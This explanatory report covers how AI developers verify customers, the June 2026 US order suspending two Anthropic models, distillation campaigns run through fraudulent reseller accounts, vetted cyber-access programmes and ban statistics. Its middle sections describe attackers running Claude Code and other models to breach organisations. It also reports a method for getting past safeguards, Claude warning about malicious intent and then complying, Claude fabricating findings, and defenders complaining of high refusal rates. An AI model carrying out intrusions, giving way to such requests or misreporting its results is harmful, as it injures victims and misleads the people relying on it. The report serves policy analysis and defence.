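However, OpenAI asks for verification before customers use particular models, features or programmes, and those who fail keep their accounts and existing access. If the bakery's owner failed the check, her agent would keep ordering flour on its current model. OpenAI also asks some users for ID to confirm that they are eligible to use its services at all. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* describes these requests as occasional and offers no exceptions.

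Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026. A spokesperson said the checks applied to a small number of cases where activity suggested fraud or abuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). In June, Anthropic revised its privacy policy to cover such checks from 8 July. The news site Techzine reports that the revision applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans but not to Team, Enterprise or API customers. The revision therefore covered people who used Anthropic's own apps but not the customers best placed to build agents.

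SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the ID checks have a narrower purpose than the policy's wording suggests. Spokesperson Michael Aciman said the checks were for a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave those users a way to appeal.

Anthropic has since started checking businesses too. In June its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, covered only individuals. By the end of August, Anthropic was also asking anyone verifying an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number, plus their own ID and possibly a selfie. Anthropic says it is rolling out verification for "a few use cases", and customers may be checked when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine monitoring. It doesn't specify which API customers have to take part, so the gap Techzine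 described in June may now be smaller, but probably hasn't closed.

### The June 2026 shutdown

A developer may know little about its customers, and this became important on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards removed, and Anthropic had released it only to a limited group. That day, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer and left its other models running.

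Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government seemed to have learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By its account, the method was mainly to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws. A demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. The company complied with the order but objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on such evidence.

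Press reports linked the complete shutdown to identity checks. Techzine wrote that Anthropic had no choice because it couldn't immediately verify users' identities. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* claims that Anthropic itself said it couldn't reliably apply a nationality restriction in real time. Anthropic's statement doesn't contain that explanation. Anthropic wrote only that the "net effect" of the order was that it had to disable the models for everyone "to ensure compliance".

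Still, the press explanation is plausible. Anthropic was checking the IDs of only a few suspicious users at the time, so it can't have known the nationality of most of the others. Even if it had checked many more users, it might not have learned their nationality, since it accepts driving licences, which usually don't show citizenship.

Business customers would have been harder still. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warns that companies might have to control access through API calls and autonomous agents as well as direct logins. Letting a foreign employee use the model inside the United States could count as an export, even if the employee reached it only through a company's internal software.

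Suppose a bank in Ohio runs a customer service agent on Fable 5. Anthropic could verify that the bank is American, but one of the engineers who maintain the agent is Canadian, and some of the people who use it are foreign students. Anthropic would have to rely on the bank to find and block all these people, which the bank could hardly do in an evening.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. In the last week of June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan doesn't list nationality checks among the conditions.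 The government had first demanded that customers be excluded, but seems to have settled for something closer to a temporary interruption of access, although the Commerce Department said it could reimpose the restrictions.

OpenAI went through a milder version of this. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, which Sam Altman said "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". It released the model family through its API on 9 July, according to its *Changelog*. Meanwhile, some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch" for AI that Europe depended on.

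They had a point, since Anthropic had withdrawn both models from everyone on the day it was told to. But it didn't, and perhaps couldn't, withdraw them only from foreigners, so Americans also lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days.

### The distillation campaigns

The strongest evidence that refused customers can still get access comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but it reported that three Chinese AI laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs for training their own models. The table shows what Anthropic reported about each laboratory.

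| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it tried to extract | What Anthropic says linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies on sensitive topics that would pass censorship | Details attached to requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, agents that operate a computer, computer vision | Details attached to requests matched senior employees' public profiles |
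| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Details attached to requests, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic writes that all three campaigns targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. Its list of DeepSeek's targets includes neither tool use nor coding, but the other two laboratories account for about 99% of the exchanges. Those two companies weren't supposed to have Claude, yet they seem to have used it mostly to learn how to make better agents.

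The laboratories reached Claude through resellers, businesses that buy access to a model and sell it to users the developer may not know. Some resellers have the developer's permission, but the ones Anthropic describes ran large networks of fraudulent accounts across its own API and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude. When Anthropic closed one account, the operator replaced it with another. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

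Across all three campaigns, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A customer could make about that many by running the 50-step job from the discussion of rate limits 13 times, which wouldn't look odd. The prompts could also seem harmless, as in Anthropic's example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. That request became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests at coordinated times.

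Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If the accounts faced any new checks, they evidently passed them within a day.

If Anthropic had required a different person's passport and selfie for each of the 24,000 accounts used in the campaigns, the operators would have needed to recruit thousands of people or obtain thousands of convincing fakes, which would probably have made access much more expensive. The checks would have worked only if Anthropic had also applied them to API customers and persuaded its cloud partners to do the same.

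The operators could also have used fewer, larger accounts. A single customer on Anthropic's Scale tier could send 16 million requests with 1,000-token prompts in a little over a day under the November 2026 input limits. That customer would have been very conspicuous, and Anthropic could have ended the campaign by closing one account. But a few dozen verified companies, each with a believable business, might have sent the same traffic over several months without standing out. ID checks would have made each account riskier for the operators, but Anthropic would still have needed to look for suspicious patterns.

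Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's claims because the company described the kinds of evidence it had, including internet addresses and reports from industry partners, but didn't publish the evidence. Anthropic also used the announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it had long supported. In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes no reply from the accused companies and notes that Anthropic hadn't announced a lawsuit against them.

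In much of the public reaction that Lichtenberg describes, people called Anthropic hypocritical. Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a case in which authors accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models, and it faced another case over data from Reddit. These complaints may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but they don't make it less likely that the campaigns happened.

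Anthropic needs better evidence for its claim that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges doesn't establish this, because a laboratory could improve its models a lot with a small number of exchanges or only a little with millions.

### Customers of customers

Even an honest reseller makes it harder for the developer to know who uses its model. If a software company builds Claude into a product with 500 users, Anthropic can check the company, but only the company deals directly with the users, one of whom might be someone Anthropic has banned.

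Anthropic tries to deal with this through its usage policy. Since 12 November 2026, customers may not resell subscriptions through outside proxies, or misrepresent their product or its end users when they build Claude into another service. The policy also applies to end users. The law firm Marks & Clerk, in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), advises companies to review their own terms of use, because a company with a chatbot built on Claude may face consequences for its users' behaviour. That gives a company with a reputation and a large contract good reason to watch its users. Another rule is unlikely to deter the operator of 20,000 fraudulent accounts, who was already breaking Anthropic's rules.

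OpenAI also lets its customers attach an identifier to each request to show which of their users it came from, and since June 2026 a dashboard has shown them which identifiers had requests blocked. The software company could then remove one bad user and keep serving the other 499. But the company chooses the identifiers. A dishonest reseller could give every request a new identifier, or use the same one for everybody, and OpenAI would learn nothing about the people behind the requests.

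A developer could go further by making resellers check their users' IDs and pass on the results. The developer would then depend on the reseller's honesty and competence, much as it depends on the customer's word about what a tool does. Banks face a similar problem when they handle money for other banks' customers. OpenAI requires services such as model routers to get its approval first, which at least lets it choose which resellers to trust.

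### Vetted access

OpenAI and Anthropic use vetted access for models that are unusually good at hacking, because people who defend computer systems need many of the same skills as people who attack them.

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer refusals on security work, and a limited set of organisations received more permissive models. By April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that protect critical software, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber*.

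In August OpenAI added two levels of access to its Daybreak programme. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends the lower one, Daybreak Blue, for most defenders. Daybreak Blue provides general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for authorised defensive work. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and provides models trained specifically for security work, which members can use to test whether an attack on a system would succeed.

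OpenAI continues to monitor and restrict members after approving them. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on approved uses, and legal attestations, which are formal statements that the customer will follow the rules. These measures cover some gaps in an ordinary ID check. Better account security makes it harder to steal a member's access, and monitoring can reveal a member who has lied about their work.

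Daybreak Red gives far more help with attacks than Daybreak Blue. OpenAI tested its models on requests to bypass logins, gain extra privileges on a computer and combine several weaknesses into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Daybreak Red model, completed 95%. These results suggest that a criminal who got into Daybreak Blue would get almost no help with the most aggressive work, though it might still help him find weaknesses. OpenAI therefore has much more reason to protect access to Red.

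OpenAI set even stricter conditions for GPT-6 Cyber, which it released in November to a limited number of Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, drawing on reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, mentions further identity and account security requirements, additional monitoring, and more frequent check-ins from the model to OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms GPT-6 Astra, its main general model, on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. So customers who can use Astra but not GPT-6 Cyber have some requests refused and usually get less capable help with the rest.

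This kind of vetting doesn't stop customers from building agents, and isn't meant to. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as an advance in cybersecurity agents and emphasises that OpenAI trained it to stay within the scope a researcher sets. OpenAI's *Daybreak* includes the Codex scaffold in what members get. The vetted customers are therefore among the people most likely to run powerful agents, and OpenAI is trying to make sure they are the right people.

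### Why vetting suits small groups

OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, but hasn't said how many have GPT-6 Cyber. Sobhan says only that a small group of firms got Mythos 5 in June, without giving a number. Both groups are tiny for companies with millions of customers.

One reason to keep such a group small is that each new member adds another way for access to leak. Suppose each member independently has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of its access, whether through a stolen key or a dishonest employee. With 50 members, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5%. With 5,000 members, it is more than 99%. Better account security would lower these figures, and a leak may not matter if monitoring catches it quickly. But a developer that wants nobody outside the programme to use a model has to be very careful about adding members.

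In its report on the distillation campaigns, Anthropic said that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations, and that it had strengthened verification for all three. Those programmes were presumably much easier to enter than Daybreak Red, but their abuse shows that people will pose as researchers to get access.

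OpenAI nevertheless wants more defenders to have its models. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support from OpenAI for those who protect essential services. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), security companies can also build the models into their own products and services. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among these companies. This helps a hospital that has no security experts. It also brings back a milder form of the reseller problem, because OpenAI has vetted the security company but may know much less about its clients.

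Vetting also requires evidence that reviewers can check. A security firm can point to its past work, its staff and a contract with the hospital whose network it tests. The bakery's owner has nothing comparable to show, because no profession or licence distinguishes people who build safe agents from people who don't. If a developer vetted everyone who wanted to build an agent, its reviewers would spend most of their time confirming that ordinary businesses are what they claim to be.

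Even for the small groups, it isn't always clear what makes a customer trustworthy. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) found developers' access decisions ad hoc and opaque. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. The paper recommended that developers test what different groups could do with different kinds of access, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing it. It also warned that developers may be tempted to admit more customers to earn more money.

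OpenAI has since said more about the kinds of checks it uses for Daybreak. Refused applicants might still struggle to find out why, judging by OpenAI's ordinary organisation checks, where it gives no details about individual decisions. Staff also can't override the results of those ordinary checks.

### Lawful users and privacy

Some customers fail checks for reasons that have nothing to do with misuse. On OpenAI's forum, the customer ryanlldridge said he had submitted a screen capture of an ID instead of a photo of the physical document. OpenAI rejected it, and he couldn't try again. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* reports that OpenAI accepted a customer's document but refused access without giving a reason. Forum posts don't show how common this is, and OpenAI may have had reasons it didn't want to reveal to someone it suspected. But a customer who did nothing wrong can't show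 that the suspicion is mistaken if nobody tells him what it is.

Russian passport holders reported more serious problems with Claude in the autumn of 2026. In The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации*, one user said he lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa and used Claude Code for work. Anthropic asked him to verify his identity and closed his account as soon as he did so with his Russian passport. New Zealand is on Anthropic's list of supported countries. Another user lost his account in the same way and said his appeal had failed. He seems to have been in Russia, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

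It isn't clear that Anthropic banned these users because of their nationality. The reports come from the users themselves, and The Insider could not establish the reason for the bans. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* mentions other people who verified successfully with Russian driving licences. Anthropic might have been reacting to earlier activity on the accounts, or treating a Russian passport as a sign that someone was connecting from Russia. The second approach would catch many people who hide their location, but also Russians who are allowed to use Claude.

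Identity checks also create sensitive records. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to collect and keep the ID and selfie. Anthropic's staff can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images or use them to train models. The June privacy policy also mentioned facial geometry templates, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. Unlike a bank card, a person's face can't be replaced after a leak. SC Media notes that users had criticised Persona's rules on keeping data and its links to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

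A developer can limit the harm by checking only suspicious accounts, as Anthropic mostly seems to do, so that most customers never have to hand over a passport. But a well-run network of fraudulent accounts may avoid suspicion and so never be checked. Verifying everyone would catch more of these networks, but it would mean collecting documents from millions of people who only want help with an email.

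The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues against a broad legal duty to check AI customers. Cato, a US think tank that favours limited government, accepts that checks may make sense for early access to the most advanced systems, but worries that wider rules would discourage speech and innovation and expose people's private information. It also doubts that regulators could tell risky cyber work from routine work. It expects them to err towards treating ordinary work as risky, which might drive companies out of security work.

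This objection is stronger against AI checks than against banking checks. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and a clerk can tell whether a sum exceeds that amount. No similar threshold separates a dangerous request to an AI model from a harmless one, because the security firm and the thief on the hospital's network may ask for exactly the same thing.

Too much restriction can also weaken defence. Axios reports that many defenders face high refusal rates from leading models. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. Refusing a small security firm may protect nobody if attackers can already get what they need elsewhere.

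Cato would rather try heavier penalties for cybercrime, better-funded enforcement and stronger security practices before requiring companies to check their customers. All of these could help, but the first two depend on catching the offender. A criminal in a country that won't extradite him has little to fear from a longer American sentence. Closing his account would at least interrupt his work, and he would find it harder to start again if he had used his own passport to open it.

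## How far did attackers' agents get before they were stopped?

In the three best-documented cases of attackers running agents on closed models, the agents had stolen data from several organisations by the time a developer closed the accounts. Anthropic discovered one campaign through its own monitoring, hasn't said how it discovered another, and investigated the third after a security company found the attacker's files.

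### The 2025 extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

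Claude did much of the hands-on work and helped decide which data to take and how much to demand. Anthropic didn't estimate Claude's share of the work, but wrote in a later report that humans had still been "very much in the loop". It also didn't say how many organisations the criminal had tried and failed to break into.

It isn't clear when the campaign started or how long it lasted. The August report mentions only "the last month", and Enterprise Security Tech's *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Extortion Campaign Leveraging Its Claude Chatbot* dates the thefts to July. But Anthropic later wrote that it had identified the activity in June. If so, either the campaign continued after Anthropic found it, or "the last month" refers to the month before Anthropic wrote up the case.

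Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical evidence with partners. It also began developing a classifier for this type of activity and another new detection method, which suggests its existing tools weren't well suited to catching it.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Three months later Anthropic disclosed a larger operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

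Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests rather than a count of tasks. People chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, and decided which stolen data to keep. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

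The estimate seems to leave out the work of building the scaffold. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people had done this work and called it the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the whole operation would have needed a team of about ten without AI. The operators also had to check Claude's claims, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

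Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and says that the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, reports from a congressional hearing that Anthropic detected it within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. The last accounts to be banned may therefore have been active for more than three weeks.

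SANS considers two weeks fast for such a complicated case, but argues that the attack moved much faster than the detection. It mistakenly says the AI made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic's announcement made the same error, which the company corrected the next day to say that Claude made thousands of requests at the peak of the attack, often several per second. That is still far faster than a person could type, but rate limits like Anthropic's in November 2026 probably wouldn't have helped, because they allow API customers thousands of requests a minute.

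Most of the 30 targets seem to have escaped a break-in, but the bans may not be the reason in every case. Some targets may have had good defences, and Anthropic hasn't said how many attacks were still under way when it closed the accounts.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Several security experts were unconvinced by the GTG-1002 report. Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. The researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses or malicious files, that other organisations can look for on their own systems. He also said the attackers had used familiar techniques that existing security tools could detect.

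Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but wanted more detail. She pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had intervened or how reliable Claude's work had been.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others it had information-sharing agreements with. This would help those organisations defend themselves, but it doesn't help small companies outside the agreements or anyone who wants to check Anthropic's claims.

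The critics mostly disputed how autonomous and how novel the attack was. Even if Claude did only half of the work, rather than the estimated 80–90%, the group would still have used Anthropic's model to break into several organisations. The dates and the number of victims matter more for judging how far the attack got before it was stopped, and the public has to rely on Anthropic for those too.

### The breach of Mexican government bodies

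Outsiders know more about a third case because the attacker was careless. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found the attacker's conversations with Claude accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT*. Check Point Research (2026) reports that researchers recovered material, including 1,088 prompts, from servers the attacker controlled. Those prompts led AI systems to execute 5,317 commands over 34 sessions.

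Most accounts describe a single operator, though Live Science refers to a small group. The operator used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to breach nine government agencies. According to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools*, Gambit's first report in February 2026 put the number at ten or more, including a financial institution. At the federal tax authority alone, the operator accessed about 195 million taxpayer records.

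Gambit's April report attributes about 75% of the commands run remotely to AI-assisted work. Anthropic's figure of 80–90% for GTG-1002 isn't directly comparable because it covers all tactical work. The Mexican operator also seems to have stayed more involved, sending about one prompt for every five commands.

VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* dates the campaign from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, or about seven weeks. The operator averaged about 22 prompts a day. A programmer could easily send a coding agent that many, so the volume wouldn't have looked suspicious.

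Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes Bloomberg's account that Claude at first warned the operator about malicious intent but eventually complied. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports that the operator turned to ChatGPT when Claude stopped being helpful. Claude's refusals may have slowed the operator down, but the operator could still use another company's model.

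Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI said it had also disabled accounts tied to the operation, according to the news aggregator Particle.news. An Anthropic spokesperson said Claude Opus 4.6, the company's newest model at the time, included tools to disrupt this kind of misuse (Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*).

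These statements don't give the dates of the bans or say whether either company had noticed anything before Gambit did. The bans may have ended the campaign, or the operator may already have taken everything they wanted.

The hacking may also have continued. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, connects the breach to a wider cluster of activity and lists certificates for that cluster's servers dated February, April and June 2026. If the same person was responsible, losing those accounts hindered them but did not stop them.

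The table compares the three cases.

| | Extortion campaign | GTG-1002 | Mexican breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | One criminal | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | Probably one person |
| Organisations targeted | Not published | About 30 | Unclear |
| Organisations breached | At least 17 possibly affected | "A handful" | Nine |
| Model's share of the work | Not published | 80–90% of tactical work (Anthropic's estimate) | About 75% of remote commands (Gambit's estimate) |
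| What first revealed it | Not published | Anthropic's monitoring | The attacker's exposed files |
| Time before cut-off | Not published | Up to two weeks before detection, then up to ten days of bans | About seven weeks of activity, but dates of bans not published |
| Developer's response | Bans, new detection tools, evidence shared with partners | Bans, warnings to affected organisations, better detection tools | Bans by Anthropic and OpenAI |

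### What difference did the closed models make?

If the GTG-1002 group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, Anthropic would have had no requests to monitor and no accounts to close. Each victim might have noticed an intruder on its own network, but would have had more trouble finding out that the same group was attacking 30 organisations. Anthropic could see these attacks together, warn the targets and improve detection for all its customers. Chocron and colleagues point out that even capable attackers often depend on hosted models, citing GTG-1002 and the Mexican breach.

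Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the group's choice of Claude strange because depending on it was such a weakness. She told CyberScoop that a state-sponsored group could have built something in-house, and suggested that this one had wanted people to notice. That is speculation, and the group may simply have wanted a better model. But she has a point that using an American company's servers is a considerable risk for a spy.

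The Mexican case offers weaker support for closed models. Gambit learned about the breach from files the attacker had left exposed, and an attacker using a downloaded model could have left similar files. Because the models were closed, their providers could cut the operator off once someone had found the files. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have had useful logs, but neither seems to have alerted anyone to the breach.

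Even in the GTG-1002 case, some organisations had lost data before Anthropic acted. In all three cases, the attackers' agents did serious damage to at least some victims before being stopped.

Stopping a campaign late can still prevent a lot of harm, because an attacker who keeps access can move on to new victims. Suppose a campaign would breach 14 organisations at a steady pace over 30 days. If the developer cut it off after a week, about 11 of them would be spared. The developer may have to act within hours to save the first victim, but a response within a few days may be enough to protect later ones.

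### Campaigns that nobody detected

These cases can't show how often developers catch harmful agents, because campaigns that nobody noticed aren't reported. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so the number excludes any accounts it missed.

The Mexican breach suggests that there are other breaches that no one has traced to an AI model. If the operator had secured their files, Gambit might never have discovered the conversations, and the government agencies might not have linked the thefts to Claude.

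To estimate what developers miss, researchers could take the campaigns that outsiders discovered and count how many the developer already knew about. For example, if outsiders had found 20 campaigns on Claude and Anthropic had already acted against 15 of them, this would suggest that Anthropic catches about three quarters of campaigns. The estimate would be too high if outsiders and Anthropic tended to find the same careless attackers, which seems likely.

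Anthropic hasn't published such a count, but its reports mention some cases that outsiders helped to uncover. Public reporting led it to a large number of accounts that North Korean workers were using to get and keep remote jobs under false pretences. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner led it to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. These cases are too few to estimate a detection rate from.

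### Has detection become faster?

There is no clear evidence that developers now catch attackers sooner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes many of them in detail but doesn't say how long Anthropic took to detect them.

Some of the durations it does give are discouraging. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, targeting 42 organisations connected with European politics and getting into at least 14. In another case, criminals suspected of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack further organisations.

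Stolen keys make it harder to measure how fast Anthropic responds. The thieves might have stopped using a key because Anthropic detected them, because its owner cancelled it, or because they had found a better key.

The examples may also overstate how far attackers usually get. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, and an attacker it banned within five minutes would probably not be among them. If automated systems now stop many more attackers at their first attempt, a report like this could leave out most of that improvement.

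Anthropic was quicker to stop some influence operations, which it could detect while people were still preparing their material. It removed a French advertising agency's network before it built a real audience, though the agency had already published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. A propaganda campaign may need months to gain readers, which gives a developer more time to stop it than a data theft does.

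Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against hacking. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 came out only in June 2026 and Mythos had few users. Attackers might also have preferred the older models because they were easier to misuse, and Anthropic could have missed some activity on the newer ones.

Attackers have become faster. GTG-1002 had been working on about 30 targets for up to two weeks when Anthropic noticed it, while a newer group attacked a similar number of AI companies in roughly four days. A developer that took two weeks to notice the newer group would have been about ten days too late to protect any of those companies. Anthropic also describes breaches that took two to three hours. To interrupt a three-hour breach, a developer would have to respond more than 100 times faster than in two weeks.

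A developer could make its progress much easier to judge by publishing four dates for each case: the first known misuse, the first confirmed breach, the first alert and the last ban. This would barely help attackers, especially if the developer waited until the investigation was over. For GTG-1002, Anthropic has published only the approximate date of detection and the length of the investigation that followed.

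## Whom have developers cut off, and for what?

In the best-known cases where OpenAI and Anthropic have cut off a customer, they objected to what a product did or to who owned it. None of these customers seems to have lost access simply for building an agent. Anthropic has also banned millions of other accounts and publishes very little about why.

### Bans by the million

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), which covers late 2024, and two later versions of that page, Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The figures for late 2025 come from a blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, which quotes the page's January 2026 version.

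| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. It doesn't explain the increase, which may be due to more users, better detection, or more people opening fake accounts in bulk.

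If someone opens 100 accounts and Anthropic closes them all, the total number of closed accounts rises by 100, but the person may already be using another one, as the resellers behind the distillation campaigns did. A rising total could therefore mean that Anthropic is catching more of the people it wants to keep out, or that the same people keep coming back.

Anthropic may also have changed which bans it counts, but this probably doesn't explain the jump in reported bans after January 2026. In August 2025 its page mentioned only violations of the usage policy as grounds for a ban. The 2026 page adds breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries. The blog post shows that Anthropic had already added these grounds by January 2026, when it reported only 1.45 million bans.

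Anthropic also made, or at least admitted, more mistakes. It overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about 25 times as many as in the previous six months. That is less than 0.4% of the accounts it banned, but only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. Many people who didn't appeal presumably knew they had broken the rules, but some may have been innocent and found it easier to open a new account or use another model.

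A wrongful ban can hurt a customer with an agent more than someone who only chats. If Anthropic banned the bakery by mistake, the flour-buying agent would stop until the owner won her appeal or connected it to another model. The figures don't show how long appeals take. According to the blog post, a whole company can also lose access at once, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic would count that as one banned account or hundreds.

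The totals don't show how many of the banned accounts used the API, or how many ran agents. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* gives three examples of grounds for a ban, none of which is running an agent: repeated violations of the usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and violations of the terms of service.

Serious hacking probably accounts for very few bans. Anthropic issued 832 bans for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. Even if all of them had come in the second half of 2025, they would have been fewer than one in 1,700 of its bans in that period.

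Anthropic publishes more detail about one kind of misuse, child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to the US centre that collects reports of such material. It says 12,614 of them came from matching files against known material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. A similar breakdown of its bans would show how many came from automated systems, from investigators and from outside tips.

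### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, covers child safety reports and government requests for user data, and links to the reports that European law requires. It doesn't give a total number of banned accounts.

Those European reports contain little about API customers. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT and its search feature, the custom chatbots called GPTs, the video generator Sora and a developer forum as the services covered, but not the API. The report also counts warnings as suspensions, and counts both actions when OpenAI takes two over one piece of content, so the sum of its suspensions can't be compared with Anthropic's bans. Anthropic's European reports cover only certain features of its Claude.ai app.

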